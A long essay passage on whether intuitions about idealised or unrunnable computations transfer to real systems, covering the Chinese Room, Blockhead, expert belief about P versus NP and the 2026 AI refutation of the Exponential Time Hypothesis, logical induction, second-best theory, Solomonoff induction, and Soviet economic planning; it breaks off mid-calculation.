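Some of the best-known intuitions in the philosophy of mind are about computations that nobody could carry out. In John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in Chinese characters, and he follows the rules and passes other characters back. To those outside, he seems fluent. Searle argued that the man understands no Chinese although he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. The usual objection is that the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

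Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in response to Searle's Chinese Room argument. He advises changing the details of such a thought experiment to see whether the intuition still holds. The Chinese Room depends on readers imagining far too little. A program that could discuss jokes, recipes and yesterday's news would have to be extremely complicated and contain a great deal of knowledge about the world. Readers instead picture a man with some slips of paper, see no understanding there, and conclude that the whole system has none, even though they haven't pictured that system.

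The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same complaint with numbers in the lectures published as *Quantum Computing Since Democritus* (2013). If each page of the rule book stood for one neuron, he estimated, the book would be at least as large as the Earth, and a swarm of robots would have to search it at close to the speed of light. He found it easier to believe that such an entity might understand something. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and the man in the room follows one rule per second, the man needs about 32 million years to do one second of thinking.

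These replies make Searle's picture much less persuasive, but they don't show that the system understands. Aaronson's robots are an intuition pump too, and neither a system's enormous size nor its dullness is a sign of whether it understands. The replies leave open Searle's claim that manipulating symbols by their shapes can never produce meaning, which people can debate without imagining a room.

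Blockhead, the lookup-table machine, relies on an even larger computation. In Block's original 1981 version, the table lists every sensible conversation that could fit in a set time, such as an hour. Block judged that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and concluded that the ability to converse sensibly isn't enough for intelligence.

The table would be too large to store in the universe even if it covered only short messages. Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a questioner who types 300 characters, or four to five lines of print, has about $2^{300}$ sensible messages to choose from, or $2 \times 10^{90}$. Even at one bit per reply, the table would exceed Lloyd's estimate of the memory available in the universe.

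In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), Dennett argued that this explosion rules the table out as an explanation of anything real, so someone who has a long, unrestricted conversation with a machine can safely infer that something other than lookup is producing the answers. Aaronson drew a different lesson in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The table proves that a computer could in principle pass any conversational test of fixed length, so anyone who insists that no machine will ever pass one must be making a claim about efficiency, for example that the program would have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

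Block foresaw the objection about size. He was analysing the concept of intelligence, so the table only had to be logically possible. This defence is fair. A competent speaker's reluctance to call the table intelligent is some evidence about what the speaker means by "intelligent", because the meaning depends partly on such reactions. But it is no evidence about how any machine that people build will work or what it will achieve. Physical impossibility therefore weakens an intuition much more when people use it to make predictions than when they use it to clarify a word.

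### Beliefs about unproved mathematics

The strongest case for trusting intuition about unrunnable computations comes from mathematics. Mathematicians are often confident of claims that cover infinitely many cases long before anyone has a proof. One example is the question of whether P equals NP. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the set for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, is in NP because checking one assignment is easy. If P equals NP, finding a solution is never drastically harder than checking one.

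William Gasarch, a computer scientist, has polled researchers three times on whether P equals NP. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought that P and NP were different, 9 thought they were equal, and 22 gave no opinion. The share who thought them different rose to 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019, when it was 99 per cent among respondents who had thought hard about the problem. The rise may mainly reflect fewer people declining to answer, since 87 per cent of those who took a side in 2002 already thought P and NP were different. The respondents also chose to take part and had read much of the same literature, so their answers are far from independent.

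Researchers' reasons for believing that P does not equal NP matter more than how many of them believe it. People have looked for fast algorithms for thousands of equivalent problems and found none. Aaronson also argues that problems known to be easy are often very close to problems known to be as hard as anything in NP, without the two groups overlapping. For example, some formulas are made of clauses with three different variables each, such as "A or B or not C". A clause fails for only one of the eight ways to set its variables, so random guessing satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing even slightly more than seven eighths, for every formula whose clauses can all be satisfied, is as hard as any problem in NP. If P equalled NP, there would be no apparent reason for Håstad's threshold to match what random guessing achieves. A reader can assess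 this inductive argument without sharing anyone's intuition.

Calculated examples support many conjectures, but they can mislead. For every number $x$ that anyone has tested, there are fewer primes below $x$ than a standard formula predicts. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the inequality reverses infinitely often. The first reversal probably occurs near $10^{316}$, which is too large to reach by counting primes. A mathematician who trusted the pattern had regular data and instant feedback, but only from numbers too small to show the reversal.

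### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 2026, AI systems settled, or appeared to settle, several conjectures at once, which gave an unusual test of expert belief. The most relevant conjecture is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three variables. Exhaustive search tries up to $2^n$ assignments for a formula with $n$ variables. Better methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of $n$, and the hypothesis states that this fraction can't be made arbitrarily small. Formally, for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ steps. This is a stronger claim than that P and NP differ, so it could be false even if they do.

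On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted it. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms count the solutions of such a formula in time

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent divided by $n$ is, up to a constant, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks to zero very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, the ratio is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.13 for $2^{10{,}000}$ variables.

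By mid-November many specialists treated the refutation as established, although no independent review had reported a result. On 7 November the news report *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) had still described the matter as open. Both companies published versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi told AFP that they are helping to organise a review with Ryan Williams of MIT (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

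Researchers therefore differ in how they describe the hypothesis's status. Brunner and colleagues write that it is false. Genewein and colleagues list "candidate refutations", and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" it. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed the consequences on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, explicitly assuming that the proofs were correct. Two separate algorithms and machine-checked proofs make a serious error unlikely. But a computer can't confirm that a formal statement means what its authors intended, so human review is still useful.

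If the proofs hold, many experts were wrong, though not all. Paturi's first reaction was surprise. Williams had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated. Hundreds of papers had used it as an assumption. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported Daniel Lokshtanov's estimate that about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination.

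The experts were wrong, but the new algorithm has been proved faster only at sizes where running it would be an unphysical computation. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm's proved running time beats the best older methods. For counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, his improved version needs about $2^{420}$ clauses, down from $2^{33{,}858}$ for the original. For general 3-SAT, he estimates about $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables. Even the smaller formula, with about $10^{126}$ clauses, would not fit in the universe, given Lloyd's estimate of its capacity as $10^{90}$ bits.

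The failure closely fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Through decades of work on formulas that people could write down, experts had learned that the difficulty grows exponentially. The hypothesis extended this pattern to formulas of unlimited size, about which nobody had received feedback. The refutation doesn't contradict the experts' experience, so their intuition remains as good a guide to practical computing as it was before.

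The distance may shrink, since Majdoddin's first improvements came within days of the announcement. But a practical version would need a new idea. Majdoddin also proved, in a simplified model of the running time, that no algorithm in a class containing all the known constructions of Anthropic's type can gain on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

New results on 3-SAT have already overturned some conclusions that researchers based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Cluster Editing is the problem of turning a network into separate groups, each fully connected inside, by adding or removing at most $k$ links. Cao and Chen conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time that grows less than exponentially in $k$. Others then validly deduced from the hypothesis, which was unproved, that no such algorithm exists. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now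 derives such an algorithm from the 3-SAT results.

Much of the rest survives in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues go back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out running times of $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent is larger than $n$ to any fixed power below 1 once $n is large enough. Under this hypothesis, many of the old results need only a tiny change in the exponent. The hypothesis predates the refutation by 36 years, so nobody designed it to get around the new evidence. But the refutation doesn't support it either, and Brunner and colleagues list further hypotheses in case this one fails too.

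### Other conjectures that fell in 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that nobody can do much better than a certain limit. Three other conjectures of that kind were also tested in 2026, with mixed results.

Paul Erdős conjectured that among $n$ points in a plane, at most $n^{1+o(1)}$ pairs can be exactly one unit apart, meaning the number grows hardly faster than $n$. Aaronson describes how a GPT model refuted this with sets of points that have $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is about $10^{-38}$. The extra factor $n^\varepsilon$ reaches 2 only at about $2^{10^{38}}$ points. As with 3-SAT, the experts' belief failed at a size that nobody could examine. This time, however, the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014, at which the factor reaches 2 for roughly $3 \times 10^{21}$ points. So even when the first counterexample to a belief is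 useless in practice, later ones may not be.

The other two conjectures held. The Unique Games Conjecture states that, given a system of simple equations of which 99 per cent can be true together, finding a solution that satisfies even 1 per cent of them is as hard as any problem in NP. Experts had long disagreed about it, so OpenAI's proof doesn't confirm any consensus. The Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture of 2009 is a better example of successful intuition. It implies that quantum computers can't greatly outperform ordinary ones at a certain kind of yes-or-no question about random data. Aaronson (2026) writes that most researchers already doubted that such speed-ups existed. In November, a company called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with a Claude model, and a Lean certificate and expert readers support it.

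Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and they are not a random sample. Aaronson warns that people hear much less about the hundreds of problems on which the models failed. A false conjecture may also be easier to settle than a true one when a single clever construction is enough to refute it.

Intuition succeeded on a larger scale with the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Most number theorists believed it before it was proved. Calculations had confirmed it for the first ten trillion zeros, though Littlewood's example shows that this is weaker support than it sounds, and André Weil had proved a close analogue in the 1940s. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026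 that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day.

Experts were right that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, but people were badly wrong about when a proof would come. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still put the proof at 2035. Earlier in 2026, *Respect the P v NP Problem* had dismissed the idea that AI would soon settle P versus NP, citing a "huge chasm" between Erdős's combinatorial problems and the Millennium Prize Problems, which include both P versus NP and the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis weakens that reason, though it doesn't refute the prediction about P versus NP.

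Mathematicians sense that a statement is true by drawing on proofs of related statements and on how the subject fits together. They have almost no comparable experience to help them guess when a machine will find the proof. As Kahneman and Klein would expect, a good judge of whether a statement is true can therefore be a poor judge of when a machine will prove it.

### Probabilities for facts that logic has already settled

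All these beliefs involve logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that logic has already fixed. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this. It requires a probability of 1 for every logical truth, so a perfectly coherent person could not be unsure about the trillionth digit of π. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that this is absurd, because a person betting on a remote digit in accordance with the theory would have to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

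Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) proposed a fix, which was to count a statement as possible for a person until that person had worked out that it was false. Probabilities could then change through calculation as well as observation. This makes it reasonable to hold a degree of belief in an unproved statement, but gives little guidance on what that degree should be.

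*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a standard for judging such beliefs over time. It describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 per cent. The reasoner whose beliefs are being judged sets new prices each day, and traders buy and sell at those prices. Each trader follows a rule that a computer can execute efficiently. A slow but reliable process keeps proving statements and adding them to a public list.

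A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. These gains and losses come from valuing the trader's shares in every way consistent with the statements proved so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose the reasoner prices a hard conjecture at 60 cents and its negation also at 60 cents. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one share will pay out, so the trader owes one dollar and keeps 20 cents, without knowing anything about the conjecture. If the reasoner keeps making this kind of mistake, the trader's profit has no limit. A logical inductor must therefore bring the sum of the two prices ever closer to one dollar.

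Calculated cases correct the prices in a similar way. Take a series of statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7", each about a digit too remote for any trader to compute in time, and let the reasoner charge 30 cents for each. A trader sells a share in every one. The slow process eventually works out the digits, and if a tenth of them are sevens, the trader gains

$$0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$$

dollars per share on average, or about 200 dollars after a thousand digits. By keeping its bets small compared with what it has already won, it can limit its possible losses. The reasoner can prevent this only by moving its price towards 10 cents. If it overshot to 5 cents, another trader would profit by buying. Nobody has proved that sevens make up a tenth of the digits of π, although they do in the trillions of digits computed so far. The reasoner can arrive at the right price without such a proof.

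Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can meet their criterion. It combines more and more of the possible traders into one, gives each a limited budget, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can't make a significant profit. They also proved that a logical inductor can assign high probabilities to statements that fit a pattern before anyone has verified each one. If a program always prints an even number, and short statements that its output is even are listed in order, one for each input, the prices of those statements approach one dollar even when running the program on each input would take far too long. A reasoner can therefore be justified, in a precise sense, in believing something about a computation it has not run.

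So it isn't irrational to give 90 per cent to the claim that P and NP differ, or to have given 80 per cent to the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2025. Logical induction requires such beliefs to fit together and to be corrected by proofs and calculated cases, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy by any stated date. The market violates the criterion only if a trader can win without limit, and any trader's winnings over a finite period are limited. The market would therefore still satisfy the criterion if one replaced the prices of the first trillion days with arbitrary numbers. Logical induction has no counterpart to the limit that the convergence theorem sets on Solomonoff induction's total error.

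The procedure is also far too slow for practical use, so a logical inductor is another idealised computation. People who cite it to support their own intuitions also need a closeness premise, that their judgement resembles the market's. This premise is more plausible for a number theorist with a long record of conjectures that others later settled than for someone judging a type of claim that no one has ever settled.

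The claim that Solomonoff induction would give general relativity a probability above 1 per cent after three particular webcam frames is a definite mathematical statement once we fix the universal machine and specify which programs count as general relativity. A logical inductor would assign that statement a probability and update it on proofs about related statements and on results from small versions of the procedure, but it could never correct the probability by observing the full procedure. Results from small versions may mislead about the full one. For primes and for 3-SAT, the cases that people could examine did not show what happens at enormous sizes.

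## When do real systems inherit the properties of an ideal?

People went wrong about primes and 3-SAT by reasoning from small cases to enormous ones. Arguments about superintelligence go in the opposite direction, from an infinitely large computation to machines that are tiny by comparison. Transfer, which means carrying a result over from an idealised model to a real system, can fail in this direction too, and physicists and economists have worked out some of the reasons.

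### Approximations and idealisations

In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) distinguishes two things that scientists often confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of a real system. An idealisation is a different system, often imaginary, some of whose properties describe the real system inexactly.

One of his examples is a body falling from rest through a thin medium such as air. If $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $k$ measures the friction, its speed after a time $t$ is

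$$v(t) \;=\; \frac{g}{k}\left(1-e^{-kt}\right) \;=\; gt-\frac{gkt^2}{2}+\cdots$$

Keeping only the term $gt$ gives an approximation of the body's speed, while imagining the body falling in a vacuum, where its speed is exactly $gt$, is an idealisation. Both give the same number, and we can calculate its error from the formula. If $k$ is 0.1 per second, $gt$ is about 1 per cent too high after 0.2 seconds and more than twice the true speed after 20 seconds.

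One can always turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the description and discarding the imaginary system. The reverse can fail, as Norton shows with solids that grow without limit. One example is a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 with half a sphere at each end, whose cylinder gets longer and longer. Its ratio of surface to volume is about 2.12 when the cylinder is 10 units long and 2.01 when it is 100, and it approaches 2. An infinite cylinder has a ratio of exactly 2, so it is a good idealisation of a long capsule. Another example is a sphere whose radius $r$ keeps growing. Its ratio, $3/r$, approaches zero, but no infinite sphere can exist to have that ratio, because all points on a sphere lie at the same finite distance from its centre.

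The ellipsoid is more deceptive. Start with a sphere of radius 1 and stretch it in one direction until the distance from the centre to each tip is $a$. Its volume is $4\pi a/3$, and for large $a$ its surface is very nearly $\pi^2 a$, so the ratio approaches

$$\frac{\pi^2 a}{4\pi a/3} \;=\; \frac{3\pi}{4} \;\approx\; 2.36$$

As the ellipsoid gets longer, its radius at any fixed distance from the centre approaches 1, so in one sense it turns into an infinite cylinder. But its surface-to-volume ratio does not approach the cylinder's ratio of 2. However long the ellipsoid is, its radius halfway to the tip is only about 0.87, and thinner shapes have more surface for their volume. Using the infinite cylinder to predict the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give a figure about 15 per cent too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not fix this.

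Physicists run into the same problem when they treat a gas or a crystal as if it had infinitely many particles. An infinite row of weights joined by springs can start moving by itself from rest, which violates the conservation of energy. No finite row can do this. In such cases, as Norton puts it, the finite systems control the infinite systems, meaning that physicists add conditions to the infinite model until it behaves like the finite ones.

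Infinite models still work well in much of physics because ordinary objects contain so many particles. Norton gives a simple family of functions to show how a limit can describe finite systems:

$$f_n(x) \;=\; \left(\frac{x}{L}\right)^{2n}$$

As $n$ grows, $f_n(x)$ approaches zero for every $x$ between $-L$ and $L$. At $x = 0.99L$, its value is about two billionths when $n$ is 1,000, so zero is an excellent approximation, but its value is 0.82 when $n$ is 10. A glass of water contains more than $10^{24}$ molecules, so it is very far along the corresponding sequence in physics. For a system near the start of its sequence, the limit may be a poor guide even if nothing is wrong with the limit.

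### The second best

Copying as many features of an unreachable ideal as possible can backfire. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one condition of an optimum can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer best. The encyclopedia article *Theory of Second Best* gives the example of a monopolist who charges more than it costs to produce one more unit. If nobody can stop the monopolist, making every other firm charge exactly its own cost of producing one more unit is no longer the best policy.

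Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, points out that two equal mark-ups can offset each other. Suppose tea and coffee each cost $2 a cup to produce and sell for $3. Both prices are too high, but they don't distort anyone's choice between the two drinks. A regulator then forces the price of tea down to $2. Someone who values coffee 50 cents more than tea now buys tea to save a dollar, even though the two drinks use equally valuable resources. The regulator has removed one of two errors and made this person's choice worse. If a third product sells at cost, the equal mark-ups distort the choice between it and the two drinks, and we can't tell whether the regulator has done good or harm without knowing more about the three markets.

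Errors of reasoning can offset each other in the same way. A woman thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then reads it in two newspapers. Such a report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Both papers copied the same news agency, so they count as one report, but she treats them as independent. She is also too cautious, and multiplies her odds by only 2 for each report instead of 4. Her odds are $2 \times 2 = 4$ to 1, or 80 per cent, which is correct. Then she learns Bayes's rule and gives each report its full weight, still without knowing about the agency. Her odds become $4 \times 4 = 16$ to 1, or 94 per cent. She now resembles an ideal reasoner more closely, but her belief is less accurate. An ideal reasoner would have considered the hypothesis that the papers copied the same source. A limited reasoner always leaves out some hypotheses,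 and may need extra caution to compensate.

Lipsey and Lancaster wrote about prices and taxes, but Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates their mathematics from the economics so that people can apply it elsewhere. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, applies it to beliefs, after explaining it with an example about fruit. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the amounts of apples, bananas and cherries, worth $ab+bc+ca$ together, and suppose a formula limits the amounts one can have. The best choice is 0.577 apples and 0.668 each of bananas and cherries, worth 1.218. Daoust then adds a constraint that rules out the ideal trade-off between apples and cherries. The best remaining choice is 0.328 apples, 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries, worth 1.108. Keeping bananas and cherries equal, as in the ideal, would give about 1.097, which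 is only 1 per cent worse. The theorem proves that copying the rest of the ideal can be a mistake, but not that the mistake is large.

The theorem also applies only when the quantities interact, so that the best amount of one depends on the others. Daoust gives the example of an ideal party with 100 guests and cake for 100. If nobody comes, baking the ideal amount of cake is a waste. Schwarz argues in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that people often read too much into the theorem. If the things that matter in themselves contribute separately to the total, and more of each is always better, the best attainable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal, measured in those things. He allows that this need not hold for other features. If the ideal setting of a dial is 7 but it can't go above 6, the best available setting may be 2.

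Most features of a reasoner are settings of this kind, and they interact strongly. If a machine with fixed computing power considers twice as many hypotheses, it has half as much time for each. Considering more hypotheses brings it closer to Solomonoff induction in one respect but may make its predictions worse.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng recommended that people who can't tell whether a step towards the ideal will help should follow the rule that would be right in a perfect world. Lipsey replied that Ng's own argument supports leaving things as they are. Suppose that the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting, which lies 3 units away in an unknown direction. A step of one unit the right way reduces the loss from 9 to 4, and a step the wrong way raises it to 16. A blind step therefore raises the loss by 1 on average, whether or not the starting point is the ideal one. Lipsey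 added that the loss can't keep growing like this forever, and that where its growth slows down, a blind step may reduce the loss on average. Engineers are usually better off than Ng's policy makers because they can take the step, measure what happens and reverse it if it doesn't help.

### When coming closer pays

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel defends approximating an ideal by arguing that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. She measures how irrational someone is by how far their degrees of belief are from the ideal. Daoust illustrates her approach with Anna and Bob, who know that something has a probability of 0.5. Anna believes it to degree 0.49 and Bob to degree 0.1. Both break the rule that one's belief should match a known probability, but Anna's squared distance from the ideal is 0.0001 and Bob's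 is 0.16.

Staffel thinks rationality is more like learning a language, where every bit of progress is useful, than like competing for a dream job, where the runner-up gets nothing. A small calculation supports her. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. These probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 1.2, and a bookmaker could exploit this by selling the person a bet that pays $1 on each outcome, for $1.20 in total. We can measure inaccuracy by adding the squared errors of the two probabilities.

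| Rain | No rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry | Certain loss to the bookmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.340 | 0.740 | 20 cents |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.725 | 10 cents |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 | none |

On the right route, each step towards coherence improves accuracy whether or not it rains, and also reduces the certain loss. Other routes can make accuracy worse. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are also coherent, but if it rains their inaccuracy is 0.5, which is higher than the incoherent pair's.

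These benefits come from having beliefs closer to ideal ones, not necessarily from forming beliefs the way an ideal reasoner does. Staffel's *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (2017) shows that ideal rules for forming new degrees of belief do not always lead to the best outcomes for non-ideal agents. The newspaper reader is an example. *Second best epistemology* (2019) makes a related distinction between norms of perfection, which describe how a perfect agent would behave, and norms of compensation, which help imperfect agents make up for their faults. For example, it makes sense for people to check their sums, but a reasoner that never makes mistakes would gain nothing by doing so.

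BSPS's *Accuracy and Coherence* argues that limited reasoners often have to trade off coherence against accuracy. For instance, a person who uses several rules of thumb, each suited to one kind of problem, will sometimes get answers that conflict. Using a single rule for everything might remove the conflicts but make most of the answers worse.

Staffel's work gives some support to the closeness premise about superintelligence. If a machine's predictions were close to those of an accurate ideal, they would usually be accurate too. But her measures require knowing the ideal belief, which is easy in the cases of Anna and Bob but not for an uncomputable ideal such as Solomonoff induction.

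### Four conditions for transfer

These examples suggest four conditions under which we can reasonably expect a real system to inherit a property from an ideal one:

1. The ideal is the limit of systems that people can build, and the property holds in the limit of those systems as well as in the ideal itself. The capsule satisfies this condition and the ellipsoid does not.
2. Performance improves steadily on the way to the ideal. It did not for the newspaper reader.
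3. Somebody knows how quickly the real systems approach the ideal, and so can tell how far a given one still has to go. The formula for the falling body provides this.
4. The feature that the ideal leaves out is not the hard part of the problem. Ignoring air is fine for an apple falling from a tree and useless for designing a parachute.

Proofs of impossibility don't need these conditions, because real machines are among the reasoners that such a proof covers.

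Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have proposed a rule much like the first part of condition 1. A critic told one of them that starting from a hypercomputer was like assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. The researcher replied that a very large ordinary computer should always be able to replace the hypercomputer, so an unbounded algorithm should be a limit of bounded ones. The rule allowed operations such as Solomonoff induction, maximising an arbitrary function, and finding a proof of a statement if one exists. To find a proof, a bounded algorithm checks all proofs of up to $n$ symbols and then increases $n$, so it will eventually find any proof there is. The researcher wanted to ask how a machine could infer people's values from their behaviour without first settling how it would find a good model of them.

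A hypercomputer can be physically impossible without being logically impossible, so the critic's charge of contradiction was too strong. But the critic had a better argument, taken from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who warned that paradoxes often come from going to infinity too early in a calculation. The critic wanted a theory that starts with a fixed amount of computing power and takes the limit only in the last step. The order matters for the ellipsoid, where calculating the ratio for each finite length and then taking the limit gives 2.36, while going straight to the infinite shape gives 2.

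### Solomonoff induction by these standards

Solomonoff induction is a limit of computable procedures. If a search runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $n$ steps, its prediction for any particular symbol approaches Solomonoff induction's as $n$ grows.

The property that makes the ideal remarkable, however, behaves like the ellipsoid's surface. By the convergence theorem, Solomonoff induction's total squared error over an endless sequence is finite. A program that runs for $n$ steps prints at most $n$ symbols, so a search with a fixed $n$ makes no predictions after that. If it then assigns every symbol a probability of one half, and the source always prints the same sequence, its squared error is 0.25 for each further symbol and its total error is infinite. This is true for every $n$, so the limit of the totals as $n$ grows is infinite, even though the ideal's total is finite.

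Letting the search grow as more data arrive doesn't solve the problem for all sources. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can run that predictor at every step and print whichever symbol the predictor gives a lower probability. The predictor will never give the correct symbol a probability above one half, so it will never learn the sequence. Solomonoff induction would learn the sequence, because a program prints it. So no machine can have the full property that the convergence theorem establishes for the ideal.

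This failure is less serious than it sounds. To defeat the predictor, the other program must do all the predictor's calculations and a little more. For sources that need less computation, a finite version of the theorem holds. Let a predictor consider all programs of up to $l$ bits that take no more than $t$ steps per symbol, with the usual weights. If one of these programs prints the data, the same proof shows that the total squared error is at most

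$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\; l$$

So the guarantee carries over to a computable predictor for a restricted class of sources. The condition about limits holds for these sources and for any fixed, finite stretch of data, but not for all computable sources at once.

Steady improvement is also only partly guaranteed. Increasing $l$ and $t$ expands the set of sources the predictor can learn without removing any. But a particular prediction can get worse before it gets better. Suppose that the next symbol will be a 1. The search has so far found only one program that fits the data, which has 12 bits and prints 1 next, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 100 per cent. Then the search finds a slower 10-bit program that also fits the data but prints 0. It has four times the weight, so the probability of a 1 falls to 20 per cent. Later the search finds a 9-bit program that prints 1, and the probability rises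 to 9/13, or 69 per cent. The prediction got worse at first even though the total weight for each symbol never fell.

Nobody can know how quickly a search approaches exact Solomonoff induction. Suppose someone could calculate how long to run the search to get the total weight within less than $2^{-100}$ of its true value. Any program of up to 100 bits that had not printed the data by then could never print them, because its weight of at least $2^{-100}$ would push the total above the true value. The same reasoning works for any length, so this person could decide whether any program will ever print the data, which would solve the halting problem. Mathematicians have shown that, in a certain statistical sense, a program that has run for a very long time will probably never stop. This gives some idea of what the search has probably missed, but a single short program that finishes late can still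 outweigh everything found before it.

The finite version approaches the ideal at a known but very slow rate, because each doubling of computing power adds only one bit to the length of the programs it can consider. A real machine that worked this way would always be near the start of its sequence, since even a computer that used the whole universe could not get through all programs of 400 bits. The glass of water, by contrast, is very far along its own sequence. Other methods may approach good predictions much faster, but their rate has to be measured, because no theorem about Solomonoff induction gives it.

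Whether Solomonoff induction leaves out the hard part depends on the question being asked. Norton remarks that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block in questions about stacking but not in questions about floating. Similarly, it makes sense to ignore limits on computing power when asking what ideal prediction means or how much the data could possibly reveal, but those limits are most of the difficulty when asking what a machine will be able to work out. An extreme case is the encrypted file of zeros, which is easy for the ideal predictor and probably hopeless for a real machine without the key.

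AIXI meets these conditions less well than Solomonoff induction does. By default, it isn't even limit computable. It also has to act, and in a world with irreversible mistakes, an agent may lose nearly all its reward through a single wrong choice.

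## Which idealised models guided practice, and which misled it?

Solomonoff induction and AIXI only partly meet the conditions for transfer. They may still be useful, because engineers have sometimes benefited greatly from ideals they could not reach. Seven older idealised models have histories long enough to examine. Three disappointed people who hoped to apply them, and four helped engineers build things that work.

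### Planning a whole economy

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a method for getting the most out of limited resources, now called linear programming, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. The planner writes the goal as a weighted sum of the quantities produced and each resource limit as a similar sum, then calculates the best plan.

Suppose a mill makes towels worth 2 roubles and sheets worth 3. Each takes an hour of machine time, a towel takes 1 kilogram of cotton, and a sheet takes 3. With 100 hours and 180 kilograms, the best plan is 60 towels and 40 sheets, worth 240 roubles. One more kilogram of cotton would add 0.5 roubles, and one more hour would add 1.5. These are the shadow prices of cotton and machine time. A manager who knows them can judge a new use for cotton without seeing the whole plan.

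Some Soviet economists hoped to run the entire economy this way. A computer would find the best plan, or at least the shadow prices, and enterprises would then trade at those prices. The ideal left out how much computation this would take and how hard it would be to obtain the input data.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated the first of these. As Shalizi (2012) explains in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the best guarantee for such a calculation, with $n$ quantities to choose and $m$ limits, is a number of steps proportional to

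$$(m+n)^{3/2}\; n^2\; \log(1/\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error the planner will accept. If $m$ grows along with $n$, the time grows as $n^{3.5}$. Good commercial software could handle 12 or 13 million quantities in a few minutes on a desktop machine, which Shalizi generously reduced to one second. The economist Alec Nove had counted about 12 million different products in the Soviet Union in 1983. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat each product in each place as a separate quantity. With only a thousand places, the calculation takes

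$$1000^{3.5} \;\approx\; 3\times 10^{10}$$

times as long, or about a thousand years for one plan.

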